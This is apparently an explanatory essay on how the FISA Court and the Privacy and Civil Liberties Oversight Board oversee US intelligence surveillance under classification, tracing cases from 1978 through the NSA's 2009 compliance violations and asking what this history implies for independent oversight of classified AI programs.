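# The FISA Court and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board: independent oversight under national-security secrecy, and what it implies for overseeing classified AI

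## What the FISA Court and the privacy board do, and how secrecy limits them

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the Board, or PCLOB) are US government bodies that check the country's intelligence agencies from inside the secrecy system. Congress created the Court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which governs surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The Court's judges rule, mostly in secret, on the government's requests to carry out surveillance. Congress created the Board in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission recommended one, and rebuilt it as an independent agency in 2007. The Board's members study counterterrorism programs and report on whether those programs respect privacy and civil liberties.

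In December 2026 the Board has only one of its five members, too few to act as a Board, because the White House removed three in January 2025. Section 702, a FISA provision from 2008, allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad through US companies without a court order for each target. It expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues because the Court approved another year of it in March and existing orders stay in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

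### Who controls classified information

Nearly everything the Court and the Board examine is classified, meaning that a government official has formally marked it as too damaging to disclose. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules. An official marks information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates can classify information, as can subordinates to whom they delegate that power. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must concern one of eight subjects, including intelligence sources and methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities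 of systems.

Access to classified information usually has three conditions, according to the IT Law Wiki, a legal reference site: a person must demonstrate eligibility to the head of the relevant agency, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and have a "need to know" the information. The finding of eligibility is commonly called a security clearance. Need to know is a narrower judgment that the person requires particular information for official work, so even a Top Secret clearance doesn't by itself give access to any particular file. An agency could therefore try to keep a cleared overseer away from a program by disputing the overseer's need to know. Congress can settle part of that dispute in advance, as it did for the Board by giving it a legal right to relevant records. Someone in the agency must still find the records and hand them over, and an overseer can hardly ask for a file it doesn't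 know exists.

Under the order, anyone who copies or summarizes classified material must also carry its markings into the new text. A judge's opinion that recounts an agency's secret filing is therefore classified too, as is a draft Board report that draws on classified material. The authority to declassify lies with the official who classified the material, that official's successor or a supervisor, so an overseer that wants to publish needs approval from the people it has been examining.

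The order bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and they must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Anyone with authorized access may challenge a classification marking without retribution and may appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. But these challenges stay within the executive branch. The rule about doubtful cases creates no right that a court could enforce, and the challenge procedure does not cover documents that a person must submit for prepublication review under a nondisclosure agreement.

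Even a single number can fall under these rules. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes yearly statistics on the FISA Court in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. In the report for 2024, it blacked out how many Section 702 certifications the government had submitted. (A certification is the yearly package of rules and sworn statements that the Court reviews to authorize Section 702 surveillance as a whole.) The office restored the figure in June 2025, once the executive branch no longer considered it classified.

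### A court with orders, a board with reports

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, has eleven judges. The court describes them as experienced federal district judges whom the Chief Justice of the United States designates for this work. They hold their judgeships for life, and no president can dismiss them. But they can serve on this court for only seven years, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. They keep their ordinary caseload at home and generally preside for a week at a time, according to the intelligence agencies' public guide, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*.

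Members of the Board have less job security. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described this structure in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a suit by two of the removed members. The statute does not explicitly give members for-cause protection, which would let a president remove them only for misconduct, neglect or a similar stated reason. The two sides disputed whether Congress had implied that protection.

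The two bodies also learn about programs in different ways. The Court waits for the government to apply, and most of its hearings are ex parte, meaning that the judge hears from only one side. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, attributes this to the statute and to the need to protect classified information. Giving notice would also defeat the surveillance, since a target who knew about a wiretap would stop using the phone. The target neither appears nor learns of the order. The Court may appoint an amicus, a security-cleared outside lawyer or technical expert, to advise it or argue a point, and a company that receives a surveillance directive may contest it before the judges. A three-judge Court of Review hears appeals. Usually, though, the judge has only the government's filings and lawyers to rely on, and nobody at the hearing is assigned to challenge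 them.

The Board's members choose which programs to review, request the records and report what they find. They can also hold public hearings at which critics speak. As long as the agencies cooperate, they can look more widely than a judge considering a single application. But the Board can't issue subpoenas. To compel a person outside the executive branch to produce something, a majority of its members must ask the Attorney General to issue one. The Attorney General may refuse, giving reasons in writing and notifying the Judiciary Committees of Congress. The Attorney General is also one of the two officials who submit the Section 702 certifications, so in a review of that program the Board would be requesting the subpoena from someone whose work it was reviewing.

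The largest difference is that the FISA Court's orders are binding, while the Board issues findings and recommendations and cannot halt a program. The government needs a judge's approval for an ordinary wiretap, and for Section 702 the judges could either approve the certification or order the government to fix its shortcomings. They can also hold a company in contempt if it defies an order to comply. One of the Board's 2026 staff reports concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity", according to PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, but the FBI does not have to follow the report's advice.

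The Board must inform the public by releasing its reports as fully as the protection of classified information permits, after a review for accuracy and classification. These reports can matter a good deal because court opinions on surveillance usually appear redacted and several months late. In 2019 a federal appeals court, ruling on a challenge to Section 702 surveillance, noted that many of the program's procedures were still highly classified and said that it had drawn its description of the program "in large part" from the Board's report. The District Court in *LeBlanc* listed several other courts that had relied on the Board's work in the same way. The Board has no power to stop surveillance, but it supplied facts that judges outside the secrecy system could use. It could do so only because the executive branch had cleared those facts for release.

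### Three forms of deference

An overseer in this position must often decide how far to trust the agency. It defers when it accepts the agency's account of the facts, reading of the law, or wish to continue a program while fixing the faults. An overseer may be strict about one of these and lax about another. An invented agency can illustrate the three kinds of deference.

Deference on facts means taking the agency's description of a program as true without checking it. Suppose the agency swears that its software deletes Americans' emails within an hour of collecting them. The judge finds nothing in the file to contradict this and approves the program, even though no one outside the agency has looked at the software.

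An overseer defers on law when it adopts the agency's interpretation of a statute because the agency holds it. Suppose the statute permits collection from any "device" that a foreign agent uses, and the agency's lawyers argue that a data center with ten thousand customers is one device. The overseer defers if it accepts this reading because nobody offered another, but not if it chooses the reading, rightly or wrongly, after hearing a capable opponent.

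Deference on remedy begins after someone has found a fault. For example, if an agency's deletion software has not worked for a year, the overseer may declare that the agency broke its rules but give it six months to fix the software and let collection continue in the meantime.

This deference is not always a mistake. The agency's engineers know their software better than a judge who is in Washington for the week, and a sudden halt could cause the government to miss a warning of an attack. The government says that more than 60 percent of the intelligence in the president's daily briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, a figure that McDaniel (2026) cites in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. A judge who believes that figure will hesitate to shut down the program over a fault that the agency promises to fix. But the figure comes from the government, so a judge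 who relies on it without testing it is deferring to the government on a fact when choosing a remedy.

The Administrative Office publishes how many applications and certifications the government submitted each year and how many the Court granted, modified or denied, but these counts do not reliably measure the Court's deference. The refusal rate depends on what the government chooses to submit. If its lawyers expect a demanding judge, they will strengthen a weak application or drop it, so a strict court and a credulous one may both end the year with hardly any refusals. The counts also do not show whether an approval rested on true statements or whether the judge checked the agency's claims.

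The units in the court's statistics also differ in size. An ordinary application concerns one target, while a Section 702 certification covers a whole program, which had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A court that refused twenty wiretaps and approved one certification would look strict in the statistics, even though the approval reached far more people than the refusals protected.

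Deference on remedy is the hardest of the three to see in such figures, because a judge can find serious faults and still approve the program. The March 2026 ruling may be an example. The Court renewed the surveillance for a year, although a US senator says it "found major compliance problems" (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the Court's conditions were without the text of the opinion. The method does not work at all for the Board, which has no applications to refuse.

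More informative evidence about deference takes longer to gather. It includes what the overseer examined for itself, whether anyone argued against the agency, who discovered an error (agencies often report their own), and how long the faulty practice continued after the discovery. Much of this evidence is in classified opinions and files, so what outsiders know about deference depends partly on what the agencies have agreed to release.

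### The question for classified AI

The same conditions now apply to some government work on artificial intelligence. A classified AI program is the development, testing or use of AI whose details the government keeps secret on national-security grounds. For example, the White House's June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed several departments to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for assessing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The Secretary of War is to take part through the director of the National Security Agency, one of the agencies that the Court and the Board already oversee. A model's capabilities and vulnerabilities fall easily within the subjects that officials may classify.

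An AI overseer is an independent institution, staffed by people, that checks powerful AI systems and those who build or use them. An overseer of classified AI programs would need clearances from the executive branch, depend on agencies for much of its information, and need their consent to publish most of what it learned. The FISA Court has worked under such conditions since 1978 and the Board since 2004. The question is whether an AI overseer could do better than they did at finding facts that an agency had not volunteered, hearing a serious argument against the agency's reading of the law, and stopping a program whose faults the agency had not yet repaired, and whether it could keep doing so under a president who wanted its members gone.

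## 1978 to 2002: a secret court for individual wiretaps

### The Keith case and the Church Committee

Presidents from Franklin Roosevelt onward approved wiretaps for national security without asking a judge. The practice reached the Supreme Court after the government charged a man named Plamondon with dynamiting a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and then acknowledged that its agents had overheard him on a wiretap. The Attorney General had approved the tap himself, to gather intelligence on "domestic organizations" that might attack the government. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), known as the Keith case after the trial judge, the Court ruled that such a wiretap needed a judge's prior approval. It held that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applied even when the aim was to protect domestic security.

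The government had argued that judges lacked the knowledge to weigh the "complex and subtle factors" in security cases, and that secrets would leak through a judge's clerk or stenographer. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, answered that if senior officials could not explain a threat to a court, there might be no probable cause for the surveillance. He noted that judges already kept secrets in espionage cases, that warrant requests were ex parte, so no opponent would hear them, and that the government could even supply the clerks. He also rejected the government's offer of limited review after the surveillance, because it would never reach wiretaps that led to no prosecution. The one-sided hearings that critics of the FISA Court later objected to were, in 1972, part of the argument for involving judges at all.

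The ruling covered only domestic groups. Powell expressed no opinion on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. He suggested that Congress might set different standards for domestic security cases than for ordinary crime and send sensitive requests to a "specially designated court".

Four years later, the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reported a Senate investigation's findings on domestic spying. The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency obtained millions of private telegrams under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the civil rights organization, for more than twenty-five years, although a report in the first year found that the NAACP tended to "steer clear" of Communist activities. Every administration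 from Roosevelt's to Nixon's let agencies handle political intelligence, and Kennedy's had the FBI wiretap a congressional staff member and a Washington law firm. One witness, who had helped plan an expansion of illegal domestic spying in 1970, said that targets drifted "from the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and then to the kid with the wrong bumper sticker.

The Church Committee found that Attorneys General had permitted and even encouraged the FBI's use of wiretaps and hidden microphones but, until recently, had failed to supervise it. Few of the cases had reached a court, and the judges who heard them had been reluctant to address the issues they raised.

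### The bargain of 1978 and its opponents

Congress, the Ford and Carter administrations and civil liberties groups negotiated for almost three years, according to The Nation's *How Do We Know FISA Is Working?* Both administrations accepted some limits because they feared that public anger would push Congress to impose stricter ones. Under the compromise, the government needed an order from one of seven designated judges before it could wiretap inside the United States for foreign intelligence. In return, the judges would hear its requests in secret. Congress had long recognized that communications intelligence was vital and unusually vulnerable. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The FISA Court's Essential Purpose* (2018) defends the Court as a warrant process built to protect that intelligence.

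Presidents also gave up the claim that they could order the wiretaps covered by the bill on their own authority. At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearings, published as *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978), Senator Birch Bayh stressed that the bill made its procedures the exclusive means of conducting the surveillance it covered. He conceded that the bill left room for presidents to claim their own authority when the target was an American abroad.

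Some opponents thought Congress had no right to regulate foreign intelligence, a view similar to the government's argument in *Keith* that judicial review would obstruct the president. A former Senate aide, writing in the Federalist Society's *First Principles*, recalls concluding in 1978 that FISA was flagrantly unconstitutional for this kind of reason.

Others feared that a secret court would make surveillance look more lawful than it was. Laurence Silberman, a former deputy attorney general, told a House subcommittee that the Court's secret, one-sided work did not fit the constitutional role of federal judges, who decide disputes between parties. Robert Bork, then a law professor, attacked the bill in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 1978. According to Meaning in History's blog post *The Flaws In FISA Revisited*, he argued that the law would protect investigators and prosecutors from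 going to jail. Law & Liberty's *Time to End FISA's "Star Chamber" Court* later also argued that the agencies themselves had demanded the law because they were nervous about wiretapping without legal cover.

Senator Robert Morgan had more practical doubts. He had voted against the previous year's bill partly because having seven judges allowed "judge shopping", and partly because the judges could not review an official's certification that the surveillance was necessary. This certification is a sworn statement about one target, unlike the yearly package under Section 702. The final law partly addressed both objections. If one judge refuses an application, the government cannot take it to another and can only appeal to the Court of Review. A judge can also review the certification when the target is an American, but only for clear error.

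The Chief Justice chooses the FISA Court's judges without a Senate vote and also names the judges of the Court of Review. This keeps the president out of the choice, but it lets one person shape both the Court and the panel that reviews its decisions. Judges cannot serve a second term, so they don't need to please anyone to be reappointed. Congress raised the number of FISA Court judges from seven to eleven in 2001.

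### How an application becomes an order

Suppose the FBI suspects an American engineer of passing designs to a foreign embassy. An agent in a field office gathers the facts and asks for a wiretap. The facts go into an affidavit, a sworn statement, but a supervisor at headquarters usually swears to it instead of the agent. Since April 2001, FBI rules have required both the field agents and the supervisor to check the draft. The Court depends on the applicant from this stage on, because if the agent leaves out that the main informant has a grudge against the engineer, nothing in the papers will reveal the omission.

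Lawyers at the Justice Department turn this material into an application. They must identify the target, set out the facts for suspecting that he is a foreign agent, and describe the communications they want. They must also propose minimization procedures, which limit how agencies keep, use and share information about Americans. The lawyers can question the FBI about weak points, but they too work from its files.

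A senior national-security official, typically the FBI Director, must certify that the wiretap seeks foreign intelligence and that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General or the deputy must approve the application. Congress meant these signatures to make named officials accountable. The certification also shifts part of the decision from the judge to the official. The judge reviews it only for clear error, which is a much weaker check than a fresh judgment, and so largely defers to the official on whether the government needs the wiretap.

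The Court usually sees the application before those signatures are on it. Walton (2013), then the Court's presiding judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government normally submits a near-final version at least seven days ahead. A Court staff attorney reads it, calls the Justice Department with questions and writes the judge an analysis of its weaknesses. The attorney may suggest asking for more facts, shortening the surveillance or requiring special reports. This is the most skeptical reading the application gets, but the government, as the applicant, answers the attorney's questions.

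The judge then reads both documents and may be ready to approve the application, may want conditions or more information, or may call a hearing. The staff tell the government which way the judge is leaning, and the government can add facts, argue against a condition or drop the request. If there is a hearing, at least the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency attend. The engineer has no lawyer there, so the judge can question the witness but cannot compare the testimony with an opposing account.

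To sign the order, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and that he is using, or is about to use, the phone. For an American, the definition of a foreign agent is tied to crime. It covers someone who knowingly gathers intelligence in secret for a foreign power in ways that "involve or may involve" a violation of criminal law. "May involve" is a lower standard than the one for an ordinary criminal wiretap. The judge must also find that the minimization procedures meet the statute's definition. The judge bases these findings on facts that the FBI chose and swore to.

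In 2002 an order against an American could last up to 90 days. The FBI generally recorded everything and sorted it afterward. An agent decided what to keep and had to discard only what "could not be" foreign intelligence, a standard that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2002) described as weighted heavily in the government's favor. The judges may check whether the FBI follows the minimization rules, but they depend on the FBI to report what it recorded, kept and shared.

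To continue the wiretap, the government must apply again. The Court keeps the staff attorney's analysis and the first judge's notes so that the next judge can see earlier doubts. But a false statement that no one noticed can pass from one application into the next. The engineer can't correct it, because he learns of the wiretap only if the government uses the results in a trial or other official proceeding. Even then, the Attorney General can ask the trial judge to review the application in private.

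### Errors in some 75 applications

The Court first clashed seriously with the government over the use of these orders in criminal cases. A FISA wiretap was in some ways easier to obtain than a criminal one, lasted longer and usually stayed secret from its target, so prosecutors had reason to want one. In 1980, in a case about a wiretap from before FISA, an appeals court ruled that warrantless surveillance had to be "primarily" for foreign intelligence. The Justice Department later came to read a similar limit into FISA. Its 1995 rules let intelligence agents consult prosecutors but did not let prosecutors direct or control the surveillance.

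The judges also approved barriers called "walls", which normally meant that a lawyer outside the criminal case read the raw intercepts and passed on only what might be relevant evidence. In some of the largest investigations, including the one into the bombings of US embassies in Africa, the Court itself served as the wall, and prosecutors could receive nothing from the intercepts without its permission.

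In March 2000 the government began to report that FBI agents in New York had passed on intercepts without the required permission. In September it admitted errors in some 75 applications related to major terrorist attacks. One certification by the FBI Director wrongly stated that a target was not under criminal investigation. Some affidavits concealed that intelligence agents had shared material with criminal investigators, and others omitted the FBI's earlier relationship with a target. More errors came to light in March 2001. The FBI had described separate intelligence and criminal squads with a wall between them, when all the agents belonged to one squad and a single supervisor did the screening.

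The judges held a special meeting in November 2000 and decided to refuse inaccurate affidavits, whether or not the agent had meant to deceive. They barred one FBI agent from swearing affidavits before them and later required officials who received certain FISA material to certify that they understood the walls. The judges had accepted the false statements until the government corrected them, and they relied on the Justice Department's internal investigation to explain the errors. More than a year later, no report had appeared. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote in May 2002 that how the misstatements had happened "remains unexplained to the Court".

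### The May 2002 opinion

FISA originally required an official to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. The Patriot Act, passed in October 2001 after the September 11 attacks, changed this to "a significant purpose" and expressly allowed intelligence officers to consult law enforcement. Attorney General John Ashcroft concluded that the government could now use FISA primarily for criminal cases. In March 2002 he issued new rules that let prosecutors advise the FBI on starting, running, continuing or expanding FISA surveillance, and asked the Court to lift the walls in all its cases.

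All seven judges then sitting joined an opinion, signed by Presiding Judge Royce Lamberth, that granted most of this request but refused an important part. They based the refusal on their power to review minimization procedures, which must be consistent with the government's need for foreign intelligence, and did not decide whether FISA allowed surveillance mainly for prosecution. FISA already gave the government lower standards, long surveillance and little disclosure at trial. The judges wrote that "coordination becomes subordination" if prosecutors can tell the FBI when to use those powers. Prosecutors could then avoid the rules of criminal procedure, perhaps by turning to FISA when they lacked probable cause for an ordinary wiretap.

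The judges' order let intelligence and law enforcement officials exchange information and discuss strategy. It barred law enforcement officials from recommending that surveillance begin, continue or expand, and from directing it toward prosecution. The Justice Department's intelligence lawyers had to be invited to every consultation, and each new application had to describe any criminal investigation of the target. The judges wrote that they had given "great weight" to the government's reading of FISA over the years, but that the courts were the final arbiters of its terms.

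They also made the dispute public. In a letter of August 2002 to three senators, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2002) agreed to publish the opinion and explained that the full Court had never issued an unclassified one. It could publish this one because the government's request had raised an unclassified legal question. Jonathan Turley, a law professor who had once appeared before the Court, welcomed the disclosure but wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *A Shot Across the Bow From the Darkness* that the Court had "all the trappings and little of the substance of a real court".

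### The reversal

In July the government filed an application that used Ashcroft's rules unchanged, rather than appealing the May opinion directly. Judge Harold Baker approved the wiretap the same day but imposed the May restrictions, and the government appealed that order to the Court of Review. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records this as the first appeal of a FISA Court decision. The Court of Review had existed for 24 years without hearing a case. One of its three judges, Silberman, had opposed the creation of the FISA Court in 1978.

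The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review reversed the restrictions in November 2002 (*In re: Sealed Case*). It began with the original FISA statute, which defines an American agent of a foreign power largely by reference to crimes such as espionage and terrorism. Evidence of those crimes is therefore itself foreign intelligence, and prosecuting a spy is one way to stop him. On this reading, Congress had never required the separation that the Justice Department and several courts had assumed since the 1980s.

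The panel also held that the FISA Court had misused the minimization rules. Those rules mainly protect information that is not foreign intelligence, and they gave the judges no basis for deciding which officials could advise the FBI. By regulating meetings inside the Justice Department, the judges may also have exceeded their constitutional powers. The Patriot Act settled the remaining question by requiring only that foreign intelligence be a significant purpose of the surveillance, which allows another purpose to be the main one.

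The panel did reject the government's claim that it could use FISA when prosecution was its only aim, and held that FISA could not be used to investigate wholly unrelated ordinary crimes. But it told judges to assess the government's purpose from what senior officials stated, without inquiring into who had started the investigation. A judge who doubted that statement was to ask the same officials for more information. The ruling thus made it part of the law that judges defer to officials on a question of fact, the real reason for a wiretap.

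The panel admitted that the constitutional question had "no definitive jurisprudential answer". It compared FISA with the criminal wiretap statute, found FISA's safeguards close to those of a warrant, and concluded that the surveillance was reasonable given the threat. The panel addressed the false affidavits only in a footnote. It suggested that confusion about the 1995 rules might have caused some of the errors, and it considered the question of whether the FBI had maintained the wall moot because the wall was no longer required.

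There is a good case that this was the better reading of the law. In its May opinion, the Court had avoided the change in wording that Congress had just made, and senators had said openly that they meant to relax the old test. The wall had also hindered investigations. An FBI agent told Congress in September 2002 that, before the attacks, headquarters had blocked a criminal investigation of two of the future hijackers because officials believed the Court's rulings forbade it. Officials had often read the restrictions more strictly than the text required. Still, a court's restrictions can obstruct intelligence work even if it never refuses an application, which gives the first group of FISA's opponents some support.

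The procedure, however, left almost no chance that anyone would defend the FISA Court's reasoning. The government was the only party, and only its lawyers argued the case. The panel accepted written briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a criminal defense lawyers' association, but noted that neither defended the lower court's reasoning. Both argued mainly that the Constitution required the old test. The government had never presented its leading argument, about the 1978 statute, to the FISA Court or, as far as the panel could tell, to any other court. The panel considered it anyway, on the ground that the proceedings were not adversarial, and ruled against the FISA Court partly on that basis.

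FISA also let the government appeal when a judge refused or restricted a request, but a target who did not know about an approval could not challenge it. Judges therefore usually risked a binding reversal only when they were too strict. In *The System of Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Law*, Swire proposed opposing counsel in appeals and a more adversarial process in the FISA Court itself.

Publication had at least led outside groups to file briefs. If the legal question had been classified, no one outside the government would have known that the judges had resisted and lost. But publication did not give anyone the right to continue the case. The government had won, and the ACLU and its allies were not parties, so these groups had to file a *Petition for Leave to Intervene and Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asking the Supreme Court to let them in. The justices refused in March 2003.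 Donohue (2021) recounts that by then the ruling and the Patriot Act had brought down the wall.

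## 2001 to 2011: the court approves mass collection and finds it was misinformed

In the fall of 2001, while the FISA Court was still enforcing the wall, President George W. Bush authorized surveillance that bypassed the Court. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gathered records of Americans' phone calls and internet messages in bulk. It also collected the contents of some international calls and emails without warrants. The government later sought the Court's approval for the program in parts, including the internet records in 2004 and the domestic phone records in 2006. By then the phone program had run for more than four years on executive authority alone, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse recounts.

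These requests covered everyone who used certain networks, unlike an application to wiretap one suspected spy. The judges had to decide whether to approve a system of collection and the NSA's rules for using the results.

### How everyone's records became "relevant"

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the internet program in July 2004. The NSA wanted metadata, which is information about a message, such as its sender and recipients, but not its contents. The government applied under FISA's provision for pen registers, devices that record the numbers a phone dials. Congress had twice lowered the standard for using these devices. Before 1998 the government needed probable cause, as it did for a wiretap. A 1998 law required only a reason to believe that the line was in contact with someone such as a terrorist or spy, and the Patriot Act of 2001 required only that the information be relevant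 to an investigation.

The NSA argued that it couldn't aim its collection at terrorists it had not yet identified. If the FBI learned that a plotter had used a certain email address the year before, an ordinary pen register would record only future messages, and the plotter might have abandoned the address. With an archive, the NSA could list every account that had been in contact with that address, called a seed, and then the contacts of those accounts. The agency expected to pass about 400 accounts a year to the FBI and CIA, a quarter of them linked to Americans.

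In the FISA Court's *Opinion and Order*, Kollar-Kotelly accepted that this method needed an archive, most of which would be unrelated messages. She agreed with the government that "relevant" can include information that may reasonably lead to directly relevant information. She therefore found the whole collection relevant, even though only a tiny share of it would concern terrorists. In her view, the law did not require a statistical "tight fit" between the amount collected and the amount that concerned terrorists. She drew on Supreme Court rulings that allowed searches without individual suspicion, including one on a sobriety checkpoint where police stopped 126 vehicles and arrested two drunk drivers.

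She relied on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) for the constitutional question. In that case, the Supreme Court held that people have no protected privacy interest in the phone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. She reasoned that if no individual email user had such an interest in metadata, the number of users affected made no difference.

This reading has some merit. Congress had plainly meant to make metadata easier to obtain, and analysts can search past contacts only if someone has kept the records. In a memorandum released in 2014, the Department of Justice made the practical argument that terrorists hide their messages among huge volumes of ordinary traffic. Kollar-Kotelly also wrote that her ruling should not serve as a precedent for collecting the contents of messages in bulk. She allowed only ten specially cleared analysts to search the archive, and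 she required the system to log each search and the NSA to destroy the data after four and a half years. Analysts could use a seed only if they had facts supporting a "reasonable articulable suspicion" that it was associated with a targeted group. She insisted that this suspicion not rest solely on an American's speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

Critics found the legal reasoning much too loose. Lawfare's *Problems with the FISC's Newly-Declassified Opinion on Bulk Collection of Internet Metadata* points out that the criminal pen register law uses the same language and lets any federal prosecutor apply for an order. On Kollar-Kotelly's reasoning, a single prosecutor could apparently collect all internet metadata. The article also calls the comparison with Fourth Amendment searches exceedingly strange, because the checkpoint cases concern whether a search is reasonable,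 not what Congress meant by "relevant".

The critics' argument is stronger. If records are relevant because a useful search requires all of them, "relevant" excludes very little. The government could use the same theory to collect every bank transfer or airline booking, as long as an official swore that analysts needed the full set. The protection then comes from the rules for searching the archive, which depend on the agency that does the searching. For an ordinary pen register, a judge reviews the application before the government collects anything about the suspect. Here NSA officials approved each seed, and Kollar-Kotelly noted that the NSA's own lawyers would have to review the legal basis for seeds that Americans used.

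She deferred to the government far more on the facts than on the law. The Justice Department had argued that she could only check that the Attorney General's certification of relevance contained the right words. She found this unpersuasive but left the question open because the government had explained its reasons anyway. On the facts, the Attorney General, the heads of the FBI and NSA and other senior officials had briefed her on the threat and the need for bulk collection, and no one appeared in court to dispute their account.

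### Phone records without an opinion

On May 24, 2006, the Court approved the phone program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. Phone companies had to deliver their call records to the NSA every day, and analysts could search them only with numbers that met the same standard of suspicion. Judges renewed the program about every 90 days.

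In August 2013, two months after former NSA contractor Edward Snowden made the program public, Judge Claire Eagan wrote the first full opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed it. Her hearing was still one-sided. *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013) records argument from Justice Department lawyers and sworn testimony from FBI and NSA staff. In October another judge renewed the program and held that *Smith* remained controlling until the Supreme Court said otherwise.

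The 2004 opinion could not fully substitute for the missing one because Section 215 had its own limits. It covered only records the government could get with a subpoena or similar order. Donohue, in *Bulk Metadata Collection*, objects that courts require subpoenas to be specific and don't allow them to be fishing expeditions. She also questions how records could be relevant to an authorized investigation that had not yet begun. For seven years no judge had to answer such objections in writing, and a majority of the Board rejected the government's reading when it examined the program in 2014.

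### Section 702: approving the rules instead of the targets

The government collected the contents of foreigners' messages under different legal authority, first the temporary Protect America Act of 2007 and then Section 702, which used an annual certification process.

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence swore to a certification and attached affidavits from the heads of the agencies. They also submitted targeting procedures, which told analysts whom they could target. These procedures had to be reasonably designed to limit targets to people believed to be outside the United States, and they had to prevent the NSA from intentionally acquiring a message when it knew the sender and all recipients were inside the country.

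The certifications came with minimization procedures. These normally required the NSA, for example, to replace an American's name with a generic term in any report that drew on that person's communications. In 2011 the minimization procedures also contained the rules on querying, which means searching messages the agencies already held. The rules covered US-person queries, which use a name, number or address tied to an American. Later certifications had to include separate querying procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service.

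A judge then had 30 days, or longer for good cause, to review the package. The judge checked whether the right officials had signed under oath, whether the affidavits were attached, and whether there was an effective date. The harder task was deciding whether the procedures satisfied the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The judge did not see or approve the individual targets. When the government sought a renewal, collection could continue during the review.

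After approval, the government sent directives to phone and internet companies, and NSA analysts picked the targets. An analyst who wanted a foreigner's emails entered the email address as a "selector", and the company supplied the messages. The approval lasted up to a year, after which the government had to submit a new package. One company resisted a directive under the 2007 law, but the Court compelled it to comply, and the Court of Review upheld that decision in 2008.

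By 2011 the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. About 91 percent came from internet service providers. The rest came from "upstream" collection, in which devices intercepted traffic as it crossed the main lines of the internet.

### 2009: search rules that had never worked

On January 9, 2009, Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA about the phone program. They discussed an "alert list" of phone numbers with the NSA and followed up the same day, according to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of US* (2009). Six days later, the government told the Court that the NSA had been breaking the Court's rules.

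The list contained numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts. Every day an automated system compared it with the incoming phone records and alerted the analysts to any matches. Each comparison was a search of the records, and the Court allowed searches only with numbers that met the reasonable suspicion standard. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list in mid-January, 1,935 met the standard and 15,900 did not. The NSA's own review gives the same split. The agency had run these comparisons since the Court first approved the program in May 2006.

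Judge Reggie Walton responded on January 28 by ordering the government to name every official who had known about the unapproved numbers and to say when each had learned of them. He also asked whether he should act against anyone responsible for misleading the Court. The NSA answered that some of its staff had thought the search rules applied only to "archived" data, not to records just arriving. In the FISA Court's *Order* (2009), issued on March 2, Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". Under that reading, the NSA could have chosen when to follow the rules, because it decided when to archive the records.

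From the start, the judges required each renewal application to include a report on how the NSA was applying the search rules. The first report, in August 2006, stated that every foreign number on the alert list met the standard. An NSA lawyer had circulated a draft and asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the claim. At a hearing that month, a judge asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the report was accurate. The agency repeated much the same description in every report through December 2008. It later told Walton that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design, which means that even an honest witness might have given the Court a wrong answer.

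More violations emerged. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realizing that they were using this database. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software so that analysts had to turn on access deliberately. Two analysts then searched with 280 more unapproved numbers. In February 2009 the agency found a second automated tool that had been making unapproved searches since 2006.

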